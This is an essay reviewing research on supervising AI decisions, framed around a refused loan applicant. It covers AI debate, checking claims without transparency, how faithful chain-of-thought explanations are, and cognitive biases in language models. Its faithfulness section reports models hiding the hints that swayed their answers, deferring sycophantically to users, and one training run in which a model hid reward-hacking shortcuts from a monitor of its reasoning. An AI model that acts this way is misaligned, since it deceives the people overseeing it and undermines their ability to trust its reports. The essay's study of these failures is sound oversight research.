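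In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent on the original claim before reading the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

### Combining several judges

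Carro and colleagues got their best results by combining judgments. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. They also tried giving more weight to confident people, so that one person who was 90 percent confident could outvote two who were 40 and 30 percent confident. The weighted vote was right in 45.8 percent of groups before the debate and 65.3 percent after it.

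Voting helps only if people are right more often than not. If three people judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time, but this falls to 35.2 percent if each is right only 40 percent of the time. Debate can therefore make voting useful by raising each person's accuracy from just below 50 percent to just above it.

Weighting by confidence makes sense here because confident people were more accurate. Among those at least 75 percent confident after a debate, 74 percent were right. Discussing answers in small groups did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

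Even with weighted voting, about a third of the groups were wrong. A bank would also have to pay three officers to read each debate.

### When people already have strong views

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject that people already cared about. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims about it were true. The AI system, GPT-4o, had sources to cite in both debate and consultancy.

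Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancy sessions. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both the mainstream group and the sceptics, so the sceptics did not simply dismiss the side they disagreed with. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy by more than seven points and raised the sceptics' by five. For the sceptics alone, the difference between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

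People who heard only one side did show some judgment. They switched 75 percent of the time when they were wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer, but they still gave up a correct answer 51 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Debate also left people with more realistic confidence. On a standard measure where lower is better and always being "50 percent sure" scores 0.25, they scored 0.23 after debates and 0.34 after consultancy.

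These results are more encouraging than Carro and colleagues', since people started above chance and finished higher. But both studies compare debate with a consultant that is wrong about half the time, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such a consultant is easy to beat. A bank would be unlikely to use a system that inaccurate. If its system were right 80 percent of the time, an officer who always followed it would be more accurate than the people in either study after a debate. To improve on that, debate would have to help her find the 20 percent of cases where the system was wrong without persuading her to reject its correct decisions, and neither study tested this.

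### When the judge is another AI

It would be cheaper to have an AI judge the debates, but Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they tried this. They used models that were weaker than the debaters:

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

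Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. The models probably knew many of the facts already, so Carro and colleagues also ran tests instructing each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not of the other three commercial models. The paper's title is too sweeping, since debate did help some weaker models. In these tests, the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if they met strong reasons, so it is hard to tell whether a changed answer reflects persuasion or a different reading of the instructions.

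Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, one model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to rely on the critic's word and check less than it did without a critic.

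A single criticism provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. One specific objection that an officer can look up may help Tomas more than a long exchange.

### Checking an answer without knowing how a system reached it

A debate can help a judge reach a correct verdict on a question she could not answer herself. Irving and colleagues show this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob knows the second number is wrong, so he picks that half, and Alice has to split it again. After six splits, she has to defend the claim that 91 is prime. The judge only needs to check that 7 × 13 = 91. For a billion numbers, about 30 splits would be enough.

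They describe such a game with a formula:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $x_0$, $x_1$ and so on are the statements in order, and $H$ is the judge's verdict. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge rules for her. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect players, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. They present this as an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and human judges make mistakes.

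Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this kind of checking "verifiability without transparency". The person tests a claim without seeing inside the system or reconstructing how it produced the answer. They consider a single AI with no opponent. For example, it might claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks some of the speaker and room requirements against her records. If she picks each check at random from $J$ requirements and makes no mistakes, the chance that a schedule with a conflict passes $k$ checks is at most

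$$\left(1-\frac{1}{J}\right)^k$$

If one of 50 requirements contained a conflict, a judge picking requirements at random, with repeats allowed, would need 149 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent. Going through all 50 would be quicker. If an opponent had already found the conflict and pointed to it, the judge would need only one check.

Opponents can't always do this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano had found in earlier debates. A debater with the wrong answer gives an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find a short reply. Bob can always tell which half of Alice's count is wrong, but an argument about whether Tomas is likely to repay may not split into parts that are so easy to check.

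Zhang and colleagues' method also works only for claims that are definitely true or false. An officer could use it to check whether Tomas has ever missed a payment, but not whether his debts are too high for the loan. The researchers have tried it only in simulations with AI systems in both roles, so they don't know how reliably people would carry out the checks.

Even when a debate leads to the right verdict, it may not show how either system reached its position. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, two copies of the same model each defended a claim the researchers had assigned. The arguments were still useful because people could weigh them against each other, but they did not explain how the model had decided what to believe.

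The same would be true if two AI systems debated whether the bank was right to refuse Tomas. One might point out that his employer renews his contract every year, and the officer could confirm this and give him the loan. But she still wouldn't know why the bank's own system had refused him. If it had scored his debt more harshly because of his name, the debaters might never mention it, and the system could do the same to the next applicant.

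## Does a language model's written explanation show how it decided?

Suppose Tomas tries a third bank, which gives his application to a language model and asks whether to lend. The model answers "refuse" and adds a paragraph about his debts and his contract. In an argument graph, the last step at least follows from the scores shown, but the model doesn't compute its answer from the paragraph. The paragraph may describe what led to the refusal, or it may just resemble what people usually write when they turn down a loan.

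A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. The model's written reasoning can therefore affect its answer only if it comes before the answer. A justification written afterwards could still be accurate, just as a person can correctly recall why she did something.

Written reasoning can be unfaithful too. The model might write only about Tomas's debts and his contract, even though his postcode made it likely to refuse him whatever it wrote first. A reader would see a sensible argument for refusing.

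### Planting a hint

Researchers can't simply look up the cause of an answer in a model's weights, so they test its explanations by introducing a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model answers A the first time and B the second, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

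*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this test well known. The researchers tried it on GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, which wrote out their reasoning before answering. In one version, the user suggested an answer. In another, the researchers arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always A. With these hints, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

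Later models write much longer reasoning, but it can still leave out what changed their answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

Explanations given afterwards do no better. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed models forum posts whose writers asked if they had behaved badly, along with an opinion from the user. In 150 cases where the opinion had changed the verdict of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, they asked the model why it had given that verdict. It almost never gave the user's opinion as the reason. On exam questions with planted hints, it gave the hint as the reason 38 percent of the time.

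A model could pass a careless version of this test by blaming the hint every time. After Karvonen and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to explain its behaviour, it blamed the user's opinion in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had mattered. It also did so in 82 percent of the cases where it had not. Researchers therefore need to count both, and one way to combine them is

$$\sqrt{r\,(1-f)}$$

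Here $r$ is how often the explanation names the hint as the cause when the hint mattered, and $f$ is how often it does so when the hint didn't matter. A model that always names the hint as the cause has $r=1$ and $f=1$, so it scores 0. Qwen3-8B would score √(0.84 × 0.18), or about 0.39.

Chance can also distort the test's result, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive evidence. Karvonen and colleagues asked each question ten times with the hint and ten times without, and counted the hint as decisive only if it raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 50 percentage points.

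Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Newer models fall for such hints less often, so researchers have fewer cases to examine. This doesn't show that the models' explanations have become faithful. Researchers also learn little from hint tests about the rest of an explanation. If the model's paragraph about Tomas leaves out his postcode but is right about his debts, it would fail a test with planted postcodes but still tell him something useful.

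### Predicting the next answer

Simulatability tests examine what an explanation contains. Suppose the model's explanation for refusing Tomas a loan is that his contract ends in two months. A predictor, either a person or another AI model, sees his application and the refusal and must predict whether the model would lend to him if he had a permanent contract.

Without the explanation, the predictor might guess "no", since everything else about Tomas is the same, but with it the predictor guesses "yes". The researchers then give the model the changed application. If the model approves the loan, the explanation improved the prediction. If it refuses again, the explanation was misleading, because the contract alone did not decide the case. Over many such questions, the researchers compare the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations.

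Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They explained the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3, all far behind current models. Two AI judges made predictions, one weaker and one stronger:

| AI judge | Gain from written reasoning | Gain from justification afterwards |
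|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| Stronger | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

The weaker judge gained more because the stronger one already predicted fairly well without help. Step-by-step reasoning had no advantage over a justification written afterwards.

The 28 human participants improved far less. Their accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, about 15 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and AI judges, but for people they mainly raised confidence. Some explanations also misled participants. After reading one that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, a participant wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

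The AI judges' gains may also be inflated. They could decline to predict, which seems to have lowered their accuracy, whereas people always had to guess. On one set of questions, the weaker judge scored 40.5 percent without explanations, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some of its improvement with explanations may therefore have come from answering more often. The AI judges also agreed with people's predictions only about 60 percent of the time, so they are poor substitutes for human readers.

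A second experiment by the same researchers gave a different result for step-by-step reasoning. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small models answered questions about a passage of text, and an AI judge predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The models' step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while justifications given after the answers raised it by only 3 to 4.

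Most of that gain had little to do with the model that wrote the reasoning. Reading Llama's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. The reasoning worked like notes on the passage, helping the judge find the answer that any competent model would give. A gain in simulatability therefore does not by itself show that an explanation is faithful.

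Mayne and colleagues tested decisions more like Tomas's. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, read short descriptions of people and predicted, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The changed cases were real cases from the same data, differing from the original in at most two facts. Five other AI models predicted the eighteen models' answers to the changed cases, and explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points.

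Those gains are larger than they look, because the predictors already did well without explanations. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide each gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If a predictor is right about 80 cases in 100 without explanations and 86 with them, the explanations reduce its errors from 20 to 14, or by 30 percent. In the experiment, this reduction ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they used the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users.

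To test whether this reflected self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models, and by less for the other families. They take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack. The models' own explanations had a consistent advantage, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation. Tomas could learn most of what the bank's model would tell him by asking any competent model to explain the same refusal.

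Explanations misled every predictor in 13 to 15 percent of cases for the smallest models and 6 to 9 percent for the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive straight into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although someone relying on that principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

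When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the changed fact was education or occupation. Changing race, sex or age did not affect how likely they were to mislead. Models seem to have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts, rather than mostly hiding prejudice, at least when there is no obvious incentive to conceal anything.

### When the behaviour is strange

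Karvonen and colleagues searched real conversations between users and chatbots for cases where a model had done something unexpected. In one, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some code, and the model misstated the range of numbers a function could produce. The function had two inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 attempts, but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The original names apparently suggested a range that the code did not have.

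An AI predictor read conversations with a language model and judged whether a particular edit, such as renaming the inputs, would change the model's behaviour. The main experiment tested three tools that analyse a model's internal activity, and none made the predictions more accurate. In another experiment, the predictors read two Qwen models' explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations didn't help either, whether the predictor was a fairly small model or Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest.

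The researchers then trained the Qwen models on tens of thousands of explanations drawn from experiments like the one with Gemma. After this training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The explanations confidently named specific causes and were often wrong. These errors could lower the accuracy of strong predictors more, because strong predictors could already work out a lot from the conversation itself.

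Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ, which seems likely. A model that predicts heart disease from a patient's age and chest pain will usually rely on sensible factors, so a sensible explanation of its prediction will usually be right. But the researchers chose the conversations because something odd had happened in them, and sensible explanations of odd behaviour tend to be wrong.

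A loan officer checking a model's decisions most needs its explanation when a decision has an unusual cause, such as a misread field or the wording of the application, but the explanation is least likely to help her in those cases. If the model refuses Tomas a loan because he has large debts, its explanation will probably include that reason, but an experienced officer might have guessed it anyway.

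### Changing the explanations

If explanations leave out causes, developers could train models to include them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a model answer questions with and without a hint. A second model read the first model's reasoning and tried to predict its answer without the hint. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence more accurately, and the researchers trained it on the successful rewrites.

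In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband had saved for himself. The user adds, "I think the answer is no." The model answered "no" both before and after training, but would have answered "yes" without the user's opinion. Before training, the model noted the opinion in its reasoning, then argued that eating the doughnut was a minor matter. After training, the model still deferred to the user, but did so openly. It argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then stated that it would change its answer to agree with the user.

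In tests with planted hints, the method raised the combined score described above by around 35 points. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, a reader could detect 87 percent of the decisive hints from the reasoning, up from 12 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. Asking only for more reasoning did little for one of the models, though whether longer reasoning makes a model less biased is a separate question.

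However, the predictions improved by only about 2 points when Hase and Potts used more general changes, such as reversing a question or asking it about something else. The score also rose only from 53 to 57 when a note marked an option as incorrect and the model avoided it. The models had learned to report one kind of influence. That is useful if a bank knows which influence to watch for, but Tomas's bank may not know that his postcode is the problem.

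Larger models might explain their decisions better without special training. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families to show what would change their decisions. For example, each model judged whether a film review was positive, then edited the review slightly to try to change its verdict. The researchers gave the edited review back to the model and counted the explanation as faithful if the verdict changed. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Larger models also made a greater share of their edits to phrases that people had marked as evidence for the original verdict.

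Other tests show no such steady improvement. Before training, the largest Qwen model that Hase and Potts tested scored the same as one about a sixtieth of its size. Mayne and colleagues found that size helped among small models but saw no clear trend among commercial ones. The film-review test may favour larger models because doing well depends on understanding reviews as well as on self-knowledge. A good reader who knows nothing about the model can still tell that changing "dull" to "gripping" will make a bad review more positive.

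Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a prompt can make explanations look better while making them less faithful. When one prompt told the models to identify the key reasons for their verdict before editing the text, the edits became smaller and matched people's choice of evidence more closely, but they changed the verdict less often. A bank that chose its prompt by asking loan officers which explanations sounded right could end up with less faithful explanations.

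Training can do the same on a larger scale. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that produced no released model. The training penalised the model for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that the penalty also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning.

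During training, words connected with such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the shortcuts themselves increased as much as the signs of them did, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts were becoming less common.

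In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run, though this evidence comes from one small run. Google uses the example to explain why it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Hase and Potts also based rewards on what a model wrote, but they rewarded it for reporting influences accurately, whereas this penalty encouraged the model to leave them out.

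### Do people explain themselves any better?

A loan officer also gives reasons when someone asks why she refused Tomas, but psychologists have long doubted that such reasons show how a person decided. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent chose the one on the far right and only 12 percent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when the researchers suggested it.

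Karvonen and colleagues found a very similar case in a language model. A user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two for a story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and explained in its written reasoning that the show was popular. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only four of 30 attempts.

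Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often work out their reasons much as an onlooker would, from general ideas about what usually causes such choices. As evidence, they pointed out that observers who only heard about a situation tended to guess the same reasons that participants gave. On this view, people's explanations are right when the real cause is also a plausible one. The findings on language models fit this view well. Outsiders' explanations were nearly as useful as the models' own in Mayne and colleagues' experiments, and the models' explanations did not help when the behaviour was strange.

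It is uncertain whether models have any privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on the same data to predict how edits would change the behaviour of one of them. That model did no better than the other. This conflicts with the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found, though the two studies used different tasks and models.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), which predates current language models, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues use the human evidence to argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. We accept an explanation of a loan officer's decision in terms of her beliefs and goals, without demanding an account of her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining decisions the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues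 think that explanations of automated decisions should take a similar form, and that describing a system's internal design would often be less helpful.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes justified, and that people should then demand more transparency from an algorithm than from a human decision-maker. They apply the argument to automated transport. If a self-driving car hits someone, an account of its apparent goals may not be enough, because the people who have to prevent the next accident may need to know how the system works.

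Zerilli and colleagues are right that human explanations are a poor benchmark. But a loan officer's ability to misreport her reasons is a better argument for checking hers than for trusting the machine's. Human-like reasons can also be inaccurate. GPT-5.2's principle about not taking active measures was wrong, though it is the kind of reason a person might give.

It is also much easier to check a machine's reasons than a person's. The bank can't ask an officer to judge Tomas 30 times with a permanent contract and 30 times without one, because she would remember him, but it can run this test on a language model in minutes. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations each took five to 15 such experiments and cost one or two dollars. It seems reasonable to require more evidence about a machine's reasons when that evidence is so cheap to get.

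These experiments can partly replace the explanation. If Tomas wants to know whether a permanent contract would have got him the loan, the bank can rerun his application with that change and tell him. But someone has to decide which changes to test, and an explanation that includes the contract gives the bank one to start with. If the explanation leaves out his postcode, it gives the bank no reason to test a different one.

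## Does human-like reasoning bring human biases into the machine?

Position influenced both Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers and Qwen3-8B, though it should not have. Language models learn from what people write, so a model that reasons in human sentences may also have picked up human weaknesses. Some researchers still want machines to copy certain human habits, because a shortcut that looks irrational can work very well.

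### The case for human shortcuts

A robot could catch a ball by measuring its speed and angle and calculating where it will land. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer points out that professional athletes use a simpler method. They watch the ball as they run and adjust their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant, which brings them to the right place. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use his example to argue that a robot using this method could still perform well while tracking only one angle.

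They collect other arguments for building such shortcuts, or heuristics, into machines. Heuristics are quick, they work when some information is missing, and they sometimes beat more complex statistical methods when there are few past cases to learn from. They can also be easy to explain. Imagine a bank that asks at most three questions about each applicant:

1. Has the applicant held the same job for at least five years? If so, lend.
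2. If not, has the applicant ever defaulted on a loan? If so, refuse.
3. If not, does the applicant have savings worth two months' income? If so, lend. Otherwise, refuse.

Researchers call this a fast-and-frugal tree, because every question can settle the case. Nora has held her job for six years, so she gets her loan after the first question. She could explain the decision in one sentence and predict what the bank would do with anyone whose file she had seen. The explanation is completely faithful, since the three questions are the whole procedure. But the procedure is easy to follow because it leaves out most of the file. None of the questions covers the amount Nora wants or her late payments, the two facts that counted against her at her own bank.

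Ignoring information can even make predictions more accurate, as Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) argue in *Why we need biased AI*. They rely on a standard result in statistics, which splits a method's average error into three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

"Bias" here means how far off the method's predictions are on average, not cognitive bias. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the method had learned from a different sample of past cases, and noise is whatever no method could predict.

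Suppose a bank has only 50 old loans to learn from. A simple rule puts the risk of default 3 percentage points too low on average, and its estimates typically vary by 2 points from sample to sample. Ignoring random noise in the outcomes, its mean squared error is 3² + 2² = 13. A complex model is right on average, but its estimates vary by 5 points, so its mean squared error is 5² = 25. With 50,000 old loans, the complex model's estimates might vary by only half a point, which would reduce its error to 0.25, far below the simple rule's.

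Fabi and Hagendorff cite a comparison in which a rule that relied only on the most recent observations predicted flu better than Google Flu Trends, which used 45 variables based on 50 million search queries. They accept that complex methods do better in stable settings with plenty of data, such as chess. Lending falls somewhere in between, because a large bank has data on plenty of past loans, but a recession can make them a poor guide to future ones.

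In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) expect people to find it easier to predict a system that reasons and behaves as they do. They add that copying human errors may be counterproductive in tasks with a correct answer. Predicting whether Tomas will repay is such a task, even though nobody knows the answer yet. If a system misjudged his risk in the same way as an officer, she might find it predictable but not very useful.

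In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) propose AI systems that model, understand and possibly replicate human biases. They select 20 that seem relevant to AI from the roughly 200 that psychologists have identified, and sort them by the stage at which they affect a person: when she sees and interprets information, values it, remembers it or makes a decision.

One example is a spam filter with two human habits built in. People who learn "if A, then B" often assume "if B, then A" as well, and they tend to assume that something with one name can't also have another. The filter did better than standard methods when trained on a small, unbalanced set of emails.

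A system can model a bias without replicating it, though. One that models anchoring could detect that an officer has just read a high estimate in another file, and prompt her for her own estimate before showing her the machine's. Gulati and colleagues offer a research agenda rather than experiments, and the spam filter supports only the use of two particular habits when data are scarce.

### When a clear rule is wrong

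The three-question tree would approve a loan for someone who has held a job for six years and defaulted twice, because it would never reach the question about defaults.

A decision tree built from real loans had a similar fault. Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, used records of 4,445 short-term UK loans, with 13 facts about each. Their software picked the five most useful facts and arranged them in a tree. Under the tree's first rule, anyone who had been in the same job for at least five years was granted a loan. This rule decided 404 of the roughly 890 cases set aside for testing, and 50 of those 404 borrowers defaulted. Overall, the tree classified 74 percent of the test cases correctly.

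They then trained ten neural networks on the same five facts and examined how the predictions changed when two facts varied together. The networks predicted that an applicant with five years in the job was about twice as likely to default if she had defaulted before. The tree treated both kinds of applicant alike. In the networks' predictions, having a fixed job also seemed to help only people with some savings.

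Gadzinski and Castello used these findings to reorder the questions and add at most one branch per question, and they report that this made the tree significantly more accurate. The improved tree was still readable, but they had to use much harder-to-read models to find out what the original tree had missed. A reader can see from the original tree that it ignores past defaults once someone has spent five years in a job, but not how much that matters.

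Fabi and Hagendorff's defence of shortcuts is weakest when they apply it to a network that classified chest X-rays. The network had learned to recognise a metal marker specific to one hospital, and it failed on images from another. Fabi and Hagendorff compare this to animals deciding from a single useful cue, and point out that the method worked well at the first hospital. But the network had learned nothing about whether a patient has pneumonia, which is what a doctor wants to know.

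Their statistical argument also covers fewer biases than they suggest. Ignoring weak evidence can make a prediction steadier, but anchoring makes it less steady, because the estimate varies with whatever irrelevant number came up.

### Biases that nobody chose

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish biases that designers build in deliberately from those that a system picks up by accident. A bank that uses the three-question tree has chosen to ignore most of the file, and it can publish, test and change that choice. If a language model raises its estimate of Tomas's risk because of an irrelevant number in the prompt, that bias is accidental, and the bank can't fix it by deleting a rule.

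Some inherited biases come from human decisions in the training data. Gulati and colleagues mention the gambler's fallacy, the belief that one outcome is "due" after a run of the other, and cite research on it among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. A loan officer might approve four applications in a row and then refuse the fifth because a refusal feels overdue. A system that learns from her files without knowing their order will treat the refusal as a sign that something was wrong with the fifth applicant.

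Other biases come from how developers train a language model after it has learned from human text. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute some of a model's habits to this later training, including a preference for the first option in a list. The three models they tested chose the first option in opinion questions 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with the 36.8 percent expected by chance. When the models compared two items, 30 to 66 percent of their choices depended on which item came first.

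### Measuring a bias

To measure a bias, researchers change something that should not matter, keep everything else the same, and record how much the answer changes. In an experiment on anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel stop at a number and then estimate what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. People who saw 65 gave higher estimates than people who saw 10.

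Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, turned this into pairs of prompts that differed only in the number on the wheel, the anchor. The study gave the prompts to six small, mostly old models, including GPT-2, recorded the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0 to 100 percent, and compared the weighted averages. Most of the averages moved towards the anchor, though by very different amounts. Because the famous question may have been in the models' training data, Valencia-Clavijo also asked about other groups of countries and left the original question out of the rankings.

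Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, uses a score that works for other biases too:

$$s=k\cdot\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1}$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the average option the model chooses without the irrelevant feature, $\mu_T$ is the average with it, and $n$ is the number of options. The factor $k$ is 1 if the feature is expected to shift people's choices towards higher options and −1 if towards lower ones. The score is positive if the model's choices shifted in the direction expected of people and negative if they shifted the other way.

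Say a bank has a language model rate Tomas's risk of default ten times, on 11 options from 0 percent (option 1) to 100 percent (option 11). On average the model chooses option 4, or 30 percent. The bank then adds a sentence with Tomas's place in that day's queue and runs the test again:

| Place in the queue | Average option | Risk | k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 4.0 | 30% | | |
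| 80 | 5.5 | 45% | 1 | +0.15 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 20% | −1 | +0.10 |
| 80, but the model moves away from it | 3.0 | 20% | 1 | −0.10 |

For the first anchor, the calculation is (5.5 − 4) / 10 = 0.15. The last row shows a reversed bias. The model's answer still depends on a number that has nothing to do with Tomas, though not in the way a person's would.

In the largest assessment, *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, using 220 scenarios they had developed with psychologists. They varied the scenarios' wording and details, collected more than 2.8 million answers, and counted how many fitted each bias. The average share of answers that fitted a bias ranged from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

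The rate of biased answers varied widely with the type of bias. GPT-4.1 gave biased answers less than 1 percent of the time in tests of confirmation bias, but 47 percent of the time in tests of judging people by how well they fit a stereotype. Larger models generally did better, although the gains levelled off above about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Models trained to reason at length were less affected by framing than others of similar size, but showed no comparable gain on the other biases.

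These percentages include errors that bias didn't cause, because Knipper and colleagues counted biased answers instead of comparing answers with and without the irrelevant feature. In one of their examples, a question mentions that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and asks how many people live in the state. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchored, since the true figure is over 20 million. But a weak model might have given the same answer without seeing the 130,000. Ignorance or guessing probably accounts for some of the smallest model's 57.3 percent.

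Some answers that count as biased are easy to defend. For example, a player can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, so taking the certain 100 counts as biased, even though a careful person might prefer to take it.

Counting can also miss reversed biases. Knipper and colleagues describe a choice between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. The first is better, because 89 percent of the patients survive, but people may prefer the second because "success" sounds better than "mortality". A model biased against positive wording would choose the first surgeon and seem unbiased. It would choose wrongly if the first surgeon's mortality rate were 19 percent, because the second would then be slightly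 better.

### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

Many psychologists attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower, deliberate thinking can correct. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, which looks like deliberate thinking. If the comparison holds, they should be less biased than ordinary models and become less biased the longer they reason.

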